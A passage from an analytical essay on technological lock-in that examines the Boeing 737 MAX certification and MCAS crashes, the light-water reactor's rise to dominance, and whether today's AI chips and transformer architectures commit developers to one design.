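One exception concerned the cockpit's warning system. Since 1982, newly certified airliners have commonly had a central display that shows pilots what has failed and helps them decide what to deal with first. In June 2012, Boeing employees acknowledged in a presentation that the 737's older warnings would not meet the latest rule. They wrote that meeting the rule would threaten the budget and schedule and significantly affect training for airlines with other 737s. They wanted the finance department's help with "our cost story", and planned to argue that compliance was impractical because its cost was out of proportion to the gain in safety.

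The FAA granted the exception. According to the House committee, pilot confusion contributed to both crashes, and some experts believe that a modern warning system might have reduced that confusion.

Every 737 Boeing sold strengthened its argument for keeping the old warnings, because more pilots were trained on them and introducing different ones in the next model would cost more. Trained typists protected the QWERTY keyboard in much the same way. Exceptions to newer rules also made it cheaper to keep an old part than to replace it, since a replacement would have to meet the latest rules. Allowing such exceptions makes small improvements easier, so it may improve safety in the short run. Over several decades, it can also leave a new model with a cockpit that the FAA would not approve in an entirely new design.

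Experts disagree about whether a completely new certificate would have prevented the crashes. A special committee appointed by the US Secretary of Transportation asked a range of experts, who consistently said that a new certificate would have led to neither closer scrutiny nor a safer aircraft. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told the Senate that this conclusion was "utterly incorrect", because the MAX had avoided many rules that the FAA had introduced since 1967.

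The Joint Authorities panel found that the FAA had followed the procedure for modified aircraft, and that this procedure worked for changes considered separately. But the procedure did not require anyone to examine how all the changes affected one another or how pilots would cope with them. This criticism fits MCAS because the danger arose from the combination of a faulty sensor, a powerful stabiliser and a crew who did not know why the nose was dropping. The same criticism would apply to a new aircraft if nobody examined its systems together.

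By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing. The engineer who had asked about the single sensor was one of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA, but did not tell the agency about the question because no rule specifically required it.

### How leaving became more expensive

The airframe, the promise about training and the single sensor were separate commitments, and the cost of changing each developed differently:

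| Commitment | Cost of changing it at the outset | Cost of changing it by March 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the 737 airframe | About $7 billion more for a new aircraft, and a delay of some years | The cost of a new aircraft, a longer delay, and more than 3,600 orders from 83 customers at risk |
| No simulator training | Some lost sales or lower prices | $200 million to $391 million owed to Southwest, claims from other airlines, and months of waiting for simulators |
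| One sensor for MCAS | Extra design work | Revised software, new tests and FAA approval |

Switching costs rose steeply for the airframe and considerably for the promise of minimal pilot retraining, but they were never high for the reliance on a single sensor. Boeing's engineers and pilots discussed a faulty sensor and decided against a redesign because they wrongly expected crews to manage the problem with familiar techniques, so the decision was not an example of lock-in.

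In January 2019, three months after the Lion Air crash killed 189 people, Boeing told the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training manual were still valid, and it recommended only Level A training on the system. The FAA reminded Boeing on March 1 that it had originally proposed Level B for the aircraft. Nine days later, another 157 people died on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. The record is consistent both with Boeing protecting thousands of orders and with its managers being reluctant, like the students in Staw's experiment, to admit that their own decision had failed.

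In January 2020, Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. By then regulators around the world had kept the aircraft grounded for ten months, so the promise of quick, cheap training was worth little. Southwest was reportedly losing $67,000 a day on each of its 34 grounded aircraft, or about $2.3 million a day. In less than six months, this came to more than the $391 million that Boeing had wanted to avoid paying.

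Boeing put the cost of the crisis at nearly $19 billion that month, almost twice the estimated $10 billion cost of developing a new aircraft. It paid for much of the harm, although no payment could make up for the deaths. The prospect of such a cost gives a company a strong reason to avoid a disaster, but only if its managers recognise the danger in time. Boeing's managers had assumed that pilots would respond quickly enough.

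Boeing kept the airframe even after the MAX was grounded. It revised MCAS so that the system uses both angle-of-attack sensors and no longer activates repeatedly, and the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. With thousands of aircraft on order, Boeing found it far cheaper to repair the software than to design a new aircraft.

### How far the commitment explains the crashes

Airbus had also put new engines on an old design, the A320, and Boeing had re-engined the 737 twice before without adding MCAS, so re-engining in general was not to blame. The difference was in the airframe. The A320 dates from the 1980s and stands higher off the ground than the 737, which gave Airbus more room for large engines. By 2011, Boeing had used up most of the space under the 737's wings. A company can therefore modify a design safely several times before the next modification creates a new kind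 of problem.

Boeing could have designed a safer MCAS while keeping the 737 airframe. It had already built a safer version for the KC-46, a military refuelling tanker derived from its 767 airliner. According to the House committee, that version used at least two sensors, had limited power and moved the stabiliser only once each time it activated. Pilots could also switch it off by pulling back on the control column. Boeing's later repairs to the MAX confirm that two sensors were possible on the 737 as well.

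Another failure had even less to do with the age of the aircraft. A warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft, because the software enabled it only on aircraft with an optional display. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 but planned not to correct it until 2020, when it expected to introduce the larger MAX 10. It did not tell airlines until after the Lion Air crash.

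An entirely new aircraft would not necessarily have been safer. Boeing's 787 was a new design, but regulators grounded it in January 2013 after two battery fires. The US National Transportation Safety Board found flawed safety assumptions at Boeing and inadequate oversight by the FAA, much as other investigators later found with the MAX. Boeing and the FAA might have made different mistakes on a replacement for the 737.

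The commitment to the old airframe created the need for MCAS and made the crashes more likely, but did not make them inevitable. The promise about training probably did more damage, because it gave employees a reason to present MCAS as a minor addition when regulators, airlines and pilots most needed to understand it. Boeing could have kept the 737, told pilots about MCAS and trained them in simulators, as it eventually did. That would have reduced its profits and perhaps delayed deliveries, but would not have required a new aircraft.

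Competition affected the two commitments differently. Pressure from Airbus clearly hastened the decision to keep the airframe. It also made cheap training a selling point, although airlines that already flew 737s would have wanted it even if Boeing had no rival. There is less evidence that competition prevented Boeing from adding a second sensor, which would have been a small change compared with the other 201 changes to the aircraft.

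### The MAX in 2026

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Starting two years later, the act barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern cockpit warning system. The smallest and largest versions of the MAX, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, were not ready by then. Boeing argued that giving them a different cockpit from the MAX 8 and MAX 9 would itself create a risk, because pilots would move between them. Relatives of people killed in the crashes and the American Airlines pilots' union opposed an exemption. Congress granted one in December 2022, but required additional safety features across the MAX fleet.

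Boeing had made largely the same argument about common cockpits a decade earlier. It had more force the second time because hundreds of MAX aircraft with the old warnings were already in service. The FAA's exemption for one generation had become a reason for Congress to allow more aircraft with the same cockpit.

The FAA certified the MAX 7 in August 2026, after a programme that began in 2018 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7*). Southwest has 256 on firm order, and about 30 finished aircraft were waiting for delivery (Corry, 2026, *EIGHT years later*). The long delay shows that using the existing certificate is no longer a quick route to approval.

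On October 20, the FAA certified the MAX 10. It is the first commercial aircraft to go through the full requirements of the 2020 law, which include stricter assessments of safety and of how pilots interact with the aircraft. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports nearly 1,000 test flights. The aircraft has an improved angle-of-attack system.

Its approval also set deadlines for the rest of the family. From October 2027, any newly certified 737 must have the improved protections, and airlines must update existing MAX aircraft by October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash. The changes include a system to handle false angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence stall and overspeed warnings. They make the old cockpit safer without replacing it, much as Google made Android safer while keeping most of its old code.

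The new small aircraft that Albaugh expected in the late 2010s has not entered service. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Boeing had begun early work on a replacement for the 737. Boeing has 1,555 orders for the MAX 10 from more than 30 customers. Ryan reports that these make up just over 30% of its outstanding MAX orders, which implies that Boeing still has about 5,000 MAX aircraft to deliver. Werner (2026), in *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery*, expects the Canadian airline WestJet to receive the first MAX 10 in 2027, sixty years after Boeing built the first 737.

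## Case study of the light-water reactor

The companies that sold the first large nuclear power stations had almost no experience with reactors of that size, yet they sold dozens. Nearly all were light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry heat out of the core. In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan (1990) uses this history to illustrate Arthur's theory of competing technologies. Cowan argues that the US Navy gave the light-water reactor a head start that no rival could make up, and that engineers considered it inferior to some of those rivals.

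### How the designs differ

When a uranium atom splits, it releases heat and neutrons, and the neutrons split more atoms. Most reactors need a *moderator*, a material that slows the neutrons so they split uranium more readily. Every reactor also needs a *coolant* to carry away the heat, which usually makes steam to drive a turbine.

| Design | Moderator | Coolant | Usual fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light water | Ordinary water | The same water | Enriched uranium |
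| Heavy water (Canada's Candu) | Heavy water | Heavy water | Natural uranium |
| Gas graphite (early British and French plants) | Graphite | Carbon dioxide | Natural uranium |
| High-temperature gas | Graphite | Helium | Enriched uranium |
| Sodium-cooled fast | None | Liquid sodium | Plutonium or more highly enriched uranium |

Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. Heavy water and graphite both absorb fewer neutrons than ordinary water, so reactors that use either can run on natural uranium. A light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water, needs enriched uranium, which contains a higher proportion of uranium-235, the form that splits easily. In the 1950s the United States owned most of the West's enrichment plants, which it had built to make bombs.

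Light-water reactors come in two versions. A pressurised-water reactor keeps its water liquid under high pressure and uses it to boil a separate supply. A boiling-water reactor makes steam directly in the core.

### From a submarine to a power station

Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor programme, wanted a compact, reliable engine that could drive a submarine for weeks without air. Engineers already knew a great deal about handling hot water. According to Cowan, Rickover chose light water before the studies of other coolants were complete.

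The Navy tried one alternative at sea, a sodium-cooled reactor in the submarine USS Seawolf, but the reactor had problems and the Navy went back to water. John Lindberg, writing in NEI Magazine, considers sodium the better coolant in other respects but accepts that the Seawolf's reactor was less reliable. Rickover's choice of water was therefore easy to defend for a submarine. A power station has different needs because it has plenty of room and must compete with coal on price.

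A budget cut led to the use of light-water reactors in power stations on land. Rickover had been developing a larger reactor for an aircraft carrier, and when the government dropped that project in 1953, he proposed building a power station instead. The work would still provide useful information if the Navy revived the carrier. The Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for both bombs and reactors, wanted to do more research first. But the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and a thermonuclear one in August 1953, and officials in Washington feared losing the lead in peaceful uses of nuclear energy too. They overrode the commission's doubts, and the station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, began operating in December 1957, after the Soviet Union and Britain had both connected reactors to their grids.

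By the end of 1960, the Navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had another 33 under construction. Westinghouse and General Electric, which had built reactors for the Navy, had finished or started eight power stations in the United States and Europe. Much of what they knew about light-water reactors had come from military contracts, so the Navy had in effect paid for early learning that a company starting on another design would have had to pay for itself.

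### How Europe and the utilities came to buy it

Six European countries founded a joint nuclear organisation, Euratom, in 1957. France hoped it would spread the French gas-graphite reactor across the continent. The US government offered Euratom subsidies, but only for reactor types that had been tested in the United States. Cowan notes that this policy considerably helped Westinghouse, General Electric and their European subsidiaries.

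Purchases on each side of the Atlantic then encouraged purchases on the other. American utilities concluded that light water must be good because Europeans were giving up their own gas-graphite design, while Europeans drew the same conclusion from a rush of American orders. In Arthur's model, each adoption makes a technology more useful to the next buyer. But here, an order could persuade the next buyer before the reactor had generated any electricity or shown how well it worked.

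The American rush began in 1963, when General Electric sold a plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, on a *turnkey* contract, under which the seller fixes the price in advance and bears any unforeseen costs. General Electric promised electricity at 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, 60% less than the Atomic Energy Commission had quoted the year before. The two manufacturers sold 13 plants at fixed prices and lost money on them.

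They had a reason to accept losses in return for early orders. John McKitterick, General Electric's vice president for corporate planning, later recalled a fear that a competing technology would overtake the company's own if utilities did not order soon. This is a clear case of pre-emption, with better evidence of motive than anything in the Boeing case, although that evidence is one executive's recollection. Competing designs were close enough to worry about but not ready to sell. The heavy-water prototypes that Sweden, France and Britain completed between 1964 and 1967 produced only 10, 70 and 92 megawatts respectively. A delay of several years would have given utilities more designs to compare, which General Electric wanted to avoid.

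Liebowitz and Margolis, critics of lock-in theory, expect the owner of a better technology to win by subsidising its first users. Westinghouse and General Electric did subsidise the first users of their light-water reactors, but the Navy had already paid for much of the technology's development, and the US government was subsidising its sale abroad. With that much help, the owner of a worse design could also have offered larger subsidies than its rivals, so the companies' subsidies do not show that light water was better.

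Governments drove the early stages of this race for the sake of submarines and national prestige, and companies took over only when there were power stations to sell. Making manufacturers liable for accidents would therefore have come too late to affect Rickover's choice or the decision to build Shippingport. Congress did the opposite in 1957, when it limited the nuclear industry's total liability for an accident to $560 million.

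General Atomic, an American company, tried to enter the market in the early 1970s with large high-temperature gas reactors. Six utilities planned to buy them, but none of those plants was built. Three of the utilities were also planning light-water plants, and they went ahead with all of those.

Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance* quotes from *Light Water* (1978) by Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian, who had worked for the American and French atomic energy agencies. They wrote that by the end of 1975 light-water reactors completely dominated the world market, and Canada's heavy-water design was the only potential competitor left. France made its last sale of a gas-graphite plant, to Spain, in 1967, and ten years later no manufacturer offered that design.

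### What buyers knew about costs

Nobody knew which reactor would produce the cheapest electricity. Between 1951 and 1953, groups of American companies studied several designs, and Theodore Stern summarised their cost estimates in 1954. The estimates were 6.4 mills per kilowatt-hour for a boiling-water reactor, 6.5 for a fast breeder (which makes more fuel than it uses), 6.8 for a pressurised-water reactor, and 10.3 for a sodium-cooled graphite reactor. Stern warned that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 might fall within the margin of uncertainty.

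Estimates from 1955 reversed the order, with light water at 14.7 mills and gas graphite at 4.7. In light water's defence, Cowan points out that the light-water figure assumed fairly small plants, which engineers expected to produce more expensive electricity. If plant size could change the result that much, neither set of estimates was a sound basis for choosing a reactor.

By 1957, many reactor experts had a design to sell. That year the trade journal *Nucleonics* published a debate between two experts who favored reactors that run on natural uranium and two who favored reactors that need enriched uranium. The natural-uranium side included a vice president of Atomic Energy of Canada, which was developing heavy-water reactors, and the enriched-uranium side included an expert from Westinghouse.

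Experience made light-water reactors cheaper. Martin Zimmerman estimated in 1982 that completing the first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12% and completing the second cut it by another 4%, for a total of about 16%. A rival design that started at the same cost would therefore look about 18% more expensive to a utility comparing the rival's first plant with a third light-water plant.

Learning to run the reactors reliably took much longer. American light-water reactors once produced only 50% of the electricity they could have generated at constant full power. Lyman (2021) reports in *“Advanced” Isn’t Always Better* that engineers and operators needed three decades to raise that figure, the *capacity factor*, to 90%. The increase gives 80% more electricity from the same plant. Some of what they learned, such as how to schedule maintenance, would help with any reactor, but knowledge of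 how hot water corrodes particular metals would not.

In the 1960s, utilities bought reactors on the promise of learning that had not yet happened. Bupp and Derian found that manufacturers claimed enormous savings for each new, larger generation of reactors, and that these claims proved far from true. In 1968, the largest light-water reactor that had operated for at least a year produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926. By December 1976, American utilities had 60 finished reactors and another 146 under construction or on order, so they would learn any lessons from the first 60 only after committing to more than twice as many again.

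### Why size made cooling a safety problem

Ordinary water lets engineers build a compact core. A pressurised-water reactor produces about 100 kilowatts of heat per litre of core, compared with about 3 in Britain's later gas-cooled reactors. The small size is an advantage in a submarine, but a compact core overheats quickly if it loses its coolant.

If a light-water reactor loses its water, the chain reaction stops because the water is also the moderator. This is a safety advantage of the design. The problem is that the products of earlier splitting remain radioactive and continue to give off heat, at first about 6% of what the reactor produced at full power. That is about 36 megawatts of heat for a reactor that generates 200 megawatts of electricity, and about 170 for one that generates 926. In a gas-cooled reactor, a large mass of graphite can absorb much of this heat, which gives operators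 more time to respond.

High pressure adds to the danger. The water in a pressurised-water reactor is at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, and if a large pipe breaks, most of it turns to steam and escapes in less than a minute. Emergency pumps must then refill the reactor before the fuel melts, which they could not do if the thick steel vessel around the core split open. Britain's later gas-cooled reactors have concrete vessels held together by many separate steel cables, and the Candu has hundreds of narrow pressure tubes instead of one large vessel, so the failure of a single part should be less serious. No light-water power reactor has ever had its vessel burst, but a few hundred reactors over several decades is too little experience to establish how rare such an event is.

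Engineers expected the containment buildings of the small early plants to hold the radioactive material even if the core melted. By the late 1960s, advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission had realised that a molten core from one of the new, larger reactors might break through the containment building. Safety now depended much more on the emergency pumps preventing a meltdown. In tests on a small model in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water escaped through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The commission held public hearings on emergency cooling from January 1972 into 1973, and some of its own experts testified that the evidence was inadequate. It tightened the rules at the end of 1973. By then utilities had ordered well over a hundred large reactors, so engineers had to meet the new rules by altering a design the industry was already committed to.

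Larger tests from 1978 onwards were more reassuring because the fuel stayed cooler than regulators had calculated. The serious accidents began in other ways. At Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979, a valve stuck open, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the reactor vessel held. At Fukushima, Japan, in 2011, a tsunami knocked out power to the cooling systems and three cores melted.

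All these cores melted because heat built up faster than it was removed, which is the weakness of a compact core. But other decisions also contributed. At Fukushima, for example, most of the backup generators stood where the tsunami could flood them. The owner could have put them on higher ground without changing the type of reactor, just as Boeing could have given MCAS a second sensor without changing the airframe.

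### Was another design better?

Cowan's case against the light-water reactor rests partly on how reliably different designs had worked. In international figures up to 1987, heavy-water reactors were more reliable. Light water did much better when Cowan averaged the results by country, largely because of excellent performance in Belgium and Sweden, but heavy water still ranked higher. Cowan also cites estimates that the Candu, a heavy-water reactor, produced cheaper electricity, though these came from Ontario Hydro, the utility that had built most of the world's Candu reactors.

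Later events weakened this evidence. In 1997 Ontario Hydro decided to shut down seven of its Candu reactors for lengthy repairs, while the capacity factor of American light-water plants was rising toward 90%. If the ranking can change within ten years, it probably depends on management at least as much as on the choice of moderator.

Britain is the best test of what might have happened without light water, because it stayed with gas and graphite until the 1980s. The results were poor at first. Its utility ordered Dungeness B, the first of the advanced gas-cooled reactors, in 1965, but the plant supplied no electricity until 1983. Cowan notes that the advanced gas-cooled reactors became more reliable than other types from the mid-1980s. Even so, the government approved a pressurised-water reactor at Sizewell in 1987. Britain had split its orders among three groups of companies with different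 versions of the design, so it learned less from each plant than it could have. Its experience is therefore evidence against British management as well as against gas cooling.

American experience with alternatives was worse. Fermi-1, a small sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan, partly melted in 1966, soon after reaching full power. It restarted in 1970 and closed permanently in 1972. Fort St. Vrain, a high-temperature gas reactor in Colorado, ran for about ten years with an average capacity factor of 14% and closed in 1989. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, accepts that light water received much more money because the Navy had chosen it. But he adds that several rivals had engineering problems that nobody solved, and thinks it reasonable to suppose that light water was better suited to what utilities needed.

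Lyman also disputes the claim that other designs are safer. Sodium burns on contact with air or water, and if it boils in the core, the reactor's power usually rises. A reactor with fuel dissolved in molten salt cannot melt down in the usual sense, because its fuel is already liquid, but it continually releases radioactive gases that the operator must trap and store. High-temperature gas reactors use fuel particles coated in layers of carbon and ceramic, which hold in radioactive material up to about 1,600°C. Above that, the particles leak much faster. Designers have often relied on these particles instead of a conventional leak-tight containment building.

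In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Report Finds That ‘Advanced’ Nuclear Reactor Designs Are No Better* (2021), Lyman says sodium-cooled and molten-salt reactors are significantly worse than light-water reactors for safety and security. Lyman adds that gas-cooled reactors may have the potential to be safer, but that nobody has proved it.

The blog post *Technology lock-in accidents* argues that American engineers had a much safer reactor in the 1950s, since molten salt works at atmospheric pressure and cannot cause a steam explosion, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules later shut it out. The safety comparison omits the hazards that molten salt adds. The timing of the regulatory claim is also doubtful, because the Commission took over from the Atomic Energy Commission only in 1975, when light water already dominated the market. Regulation may have helped to maintain that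 dominance, but it played a smaller part in establishing it.

Lyman's argument has limits too. The assessment covers sodium-cooled, high-temperature gas and molten salt reactors, but not the Candu or Britain's carbon dioxide-cooled reactors, which are the strongest candidates for a working design that was better than light water. It also relies mainly on qualitative judgement, because the safety data on the alternatives are not as good as the data on light water. Light water's success created that gap, because people who stop using a technology also stop learning about it, as in the bandit model described earlier.

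Cowan grants that nobody can prove light water inferior. Cowan defines the superior technology as the one that would have brought the greatest net benefit if it had been the one to survive. Measuring that would require knowing what the Candu or the gas-cooled reactor would be like after the same investment and the same decades of use. The history provides good evidence that the Navy's early choice gave light water a lead that had little to do with its merits as a power station, but much weaker evidence that a safer reactor was available when utilities began to order in 1963. Utilities could have ordered fewer and smaller reactors until they had run some, which would have been prudent whichever design was best.

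### Where the alternatives stand in 2026

The costs of switching to a different type of reactor fall on those who design, license, fuel and build reactors. Households need not change anything, whereas an office that gives up QWERTY must retrain its typists. A utility can also add a gas-cooled plant to the grid without closing its light-water plants. In 2017 the US Department of Energy estimated that a first commercial demonstration of a sodium-cooled or high-temperature gas reactor would cost about $4 billion and take 13 to 15 years. A molten salt reactor would need another $2 billion to $4 billion and 20 more years. There is no comparable estimate from the 1950s, so nobody can say exactly how much these costs have risen.

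Some countries continued to pursue other designs. Canada still runs CANDU reactors, Lyman lists two large sodium-cooled reactors operating in Russia in 2021, and China connected two high-temperature gas-cooled reactors to its grid that year.

In the United States, regulation now seems a smaller obstacle than it was. Lindberg had warned that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's detailed rules had developed around light-water reactors and would make other designs hard to license. But in November 2026, the commission issued a construction permit for four of X-energy's Xe-100 high-temperature gas reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas. No American reactor of that kind had received one for nearly 60 years, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). The review took 18 months and used a framework meant to suit any reactor technology. The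 permit for a small light-water reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, took 14 months, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation’s First Small Modular Reactor* (2026). If the two reviews are typical, choosing a design other than light water now adds about four months to the construction-permit review. X-energy will still need a separate licence to operate the plant.

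A fast review may mean that the rules have become fairer to new designs, or that the commission has become less demanding. X-energy's chief executive credits reforms by Congress and the commission's efficient work. Five years earlier, Lyman called the commission a far weaker regulator than it had been in the 1990s, when it said it would want prototype data before licensing either a sodium-cooled or a high-temperature gas reactor. Skipping the prototype would repeat what utilities did in 1968, when they ordered reactors several times larger than any that had operated for a year. However, the Xe-100 is small, at 80 megawatts per reactor, and Germany and China have both run reactors with similar fuel.

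Its developers also think the coated fuel will make the plant safe enough that regulators could allow an emergency planning zone of 400 metres around it, compared with 10 miles for a conventional light-water reactor. A smaller zone makes it easier to build near factories, so a developer could profit from greater safety if the fuel performs as well as expected.

Fuel is a harder problem. Today's power reactors use uranium enriched to 3.5–5%, while many of the new designs need 5–20%. The United States has no commercial source of this fuel, known as HALEU. World Nuclear News' *X-Energy and Centrus sign HALEU supply agreement* (2026) describes a "chicken and egg" problem, in which reactor developers want assured fuel before they build and fuel companies want assured customers before they invest. In 2021 the only planned American plant, a government-funded pilot run by Centrus, was due to make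 900 kilograms a year, while Lyman estimated that a single small reactor could need a few tons.

Developers and the government are partly addressing this by paying early. X-energy has agreed to make advance payments so that Centrus can expand, and the government has funded the company's HALEU work since 2019. But the fuel will take years to arrive. Centrus plans to begin deliveries to Oklo, another reactor developer, in 2029, according to World Nuclear News' *Centrus, Oklo HALEU agreement to support reactor deployment* (2026). By contrast, a company building a light-water reactor can buy fuel from an industry that already supplies almost every reactor in the world.

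The sodium-cooled Natrium reactor in Wyoming is further along than the Xe-100. TerraPower, its developer, officially began building it in April 2026. In September the main contractor, Bechtel, withdrew from the next phase. *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that TerraPower will seek a replacement and does not expect a delay. *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project* (Bleizeffer, 2026) notes that the company still plans to have the reactor in service in 2031. When the Department of Energy chose Natrium and the Xe-100 for public funding in 2020, it wanted both running by 2027.

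Lindberg suggested that new designs might get started in niche markets, such as industrial heat, where light-water reactors are at a disadvantage because they run at only about 300°C. In 2021, Lyman objected to this kind of proposal, saying that industrial companies had shown little interest. Dow's 2023 agreement with X-energy is some evidence for Lindberg's suggestion, since the proposed plant in Texas would supply high-temperature steam as well as electricity. But Dow has not yet decided to build it. It expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, and if it goes ahead, the reactors could start up in the early 2030s.

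## Whether AI architectures and chips are locked in

Light water became the standard for power stations partly because the US Navy had already paid to develop it. Video game players similarly helped pay for the chips now used to train neural networks. Engineers built the graphics processing unit (GPU) to draw moving images, which requires many simple calculations at once. In the 2000s, researchers began using GPUs to train neural networks, which requires similar arithmetic. Frontier developers now use GPUs or specialised chips that do similar work. If they found an architecture safer than the transformer, could they still afford to switch to it?

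### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost out for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but had to run them on ordinary processors, which are slow at multiplying matrices, the large grids of numbers that neural networks depend on. In 2012, researchers at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

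Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers favoured LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suited systems of logical rules but made neural networks cumbersome to write. Several groups built special chips for neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s, but too few customers bought them to fund improvements. GPUs avoided this problem because gamers were already buying them.

Hooker warned that specialised AI chips would cause more research ideas to lose out. The capsule network, which was designed to handle rotated objects better than existing networks, may be one example. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, because some of its steps do not fit the matrix multiplication that these chips do best. This shows that current chips can put unconventional ideas at a disadvantage, but not that capsule networks would have succeeded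 on different hardware. Hooker accepts that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on other hardware, and Cowan faced the same difficulty with reactors.

### How the transformer's lead grew

Transformers suited GPUs from the start. Earlier language networks processed a sentence one word at a time, and each step needed the result of the one before. During training, a transformer can process all the words of a passage at once, which keeps the many small processors on a GPU busy.

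Chip designers and programmers then adapted their work to the transformer. *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) describes how teams increasingly develop chips and AI software together. For example, FlashAttention rearranges the transformer's attention calculation to suit how a GPU moves data in and out of memory. Such work makes transformers cheaper to run, which attracts more users and gives chip designers another reason to design for transformers.

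Existing skills and code strengthen the cycle. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, point to the enormous effort behind code libraries such as PyTorch and the intuition researchers have developed about how to make neural networks work. A very different method has neither, so even a good idea will probably perform worse at first. They call the switching cost "extremely high". Their strongest examples, however, compare neural networks with entirely different methods. Switching between neural network architectures is easier because the same libraries and much of the same experience still apply.

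Part of the transformer's lead in image recognition came from better engineering. Fishman and Hancox-Li cite research in which an older design, the convolutional network, became competitive on large image collections once researchers added improvements developed for transformers. This suggests that the transformer's success in image recognition owed something to timing, and it shows that an older design can catch up by adopting a newer one's improvements.

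Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, can also favour the leading design. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) describes a feedback loop between benchmarks and the types of model that do well on them.

The available measurements of research concentration are several years old. In 2022, Fishman and Hancox-Li found that transformers held the top five places on the largest image classification benchmark and led in speech recognition and most language tasks. *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) found that the diversity of topics in research papers had stagnated, and that companies' research was less diverse than universities'. Neither result shows lock-in on its own, because researchers would also concentrate on the transformer if it were the best design.

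### What the spending is tied to

Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Only the part that Anthropic can neither cancel nor resell is sunk. How much of the total a change of architecture would waste depends on what the money buys:

| Investment | Usefulness for a different architecture |
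|---|---|
| Land, buildings, power and cooling | Full |
| GPUs and similar chips | High if the architecture relies on matrix multiplication, otherwise low |
| Chips that run only transformers | Little or none |
| Software tuned to one architecture | Programmers must rewrite much of it |
| Trained weights | Usually low, though developers can sometimes reuse part of them |

Most of the physical investment would therefore serve many architectures. Chips that run only transformers, such as the one the start-up Etched announced in 2024, are the exception.

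A partial mismatch between an architecture and existing chips could still be expensive. Suppose a company has $100 billion worth of chips and finds a safer architecture that uses them 10% less efficiently. Switching would cost it the equivalent of $10 billion in computing. If the new architecture ran at a tenth of the speed, as an unusual design might, the loss would be $90 billion.

The company could order chips that suit the new architecture. Hooker estimated in 2020 that developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million, and even ten times as much would be small beside $895 billion. The development time is a bigger obstacle, because it takes two to three years, and rivals could release several generations of models in that time. Chip makers also need a use that will last more than three years for a design to be profitable, so they are reluctant to build for an untried architecture.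 Researchers in turn have little reason to work on an architecture that no chip runs well. Suppliers of reactor fuel and developers of new reactors have similarly been waiting for each other.

Chip buyers also face the opposite risk. Yazdanbakhsh warns that hardware built for the transformers of 2020 may soon be out of date if later models use new kinds of attention, and recommends chips that programmers can adapt after manufacture. A company that expects its models to change has a commercial reason to pay for that flexibility, and the same flexibility makes it easier to adopt a safer architecture later.

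Spending on this scale probably commits a company more to keeping up its pace than to a particular architecture. The company owes the payments whichever design it uses, so it must keep selling. A six-month delay to fix a safety problem costs more while the company is paying for hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing.

### Models that depart from the standard transformer

Developers have a reason to look for alternatives to attention, because it takes so much computation on long texts. A transformer compares each word with every earlier one, so a text of n words takes about n²/2 comparisons in each attention layer, or about 500,000 for 1,000 words and 5 billion for 100,000 words. Some alternatives, such as the Mamba architecture, keep a running summary of fixed size, so the computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. The summary may lose details that attention would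 have found, so several developers have combined the two methods.

In March 2024, the Israeli company AI21 released Jamba, a language model that uses attention in one layer out of eight and Mamba in the rest. By October 2025, MiniMax and Alibaba in China and IBM in the United States had released hybrids of their own. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next kept full attention in one layer out of four, which cuts the memory needed for earlier words to roughly a quarter.

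MiniMax, which had released a hybrid in January 2025, then returned to full attention throughout its M2 model that October. Its researchers explained that their hybrids had matched full attention on standard tests but fell short on complex multi-step reasoning, and that the software for the newer methods was less mature. The second reason is what the hardware lottery would predict. But MiniMax was able to leave full attention and return to it within nine months, so it was not locked in to either architecture.

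Developers can sometimes switch architectures without training a new model from scratch. In *The Mamba in the Llama*, Wang, Paliotta and colleagues (2024) turned trained transformers into hybrids by reusing some of their weights and training them further. This took much less compute than starting again, but their models were far smaller than today's leading ones.

Text diffusion is a larger departure. The model starts with a passage of blanks or random words and revises many of them at once until the text makes sense, instead of writing from left to right. The start-up Inception Labs released a model of this kind in early 2025, and Google presented an experimental one, Gemini Diffusion, that May. Both still rely on matrix multiplication and can use existing chips.

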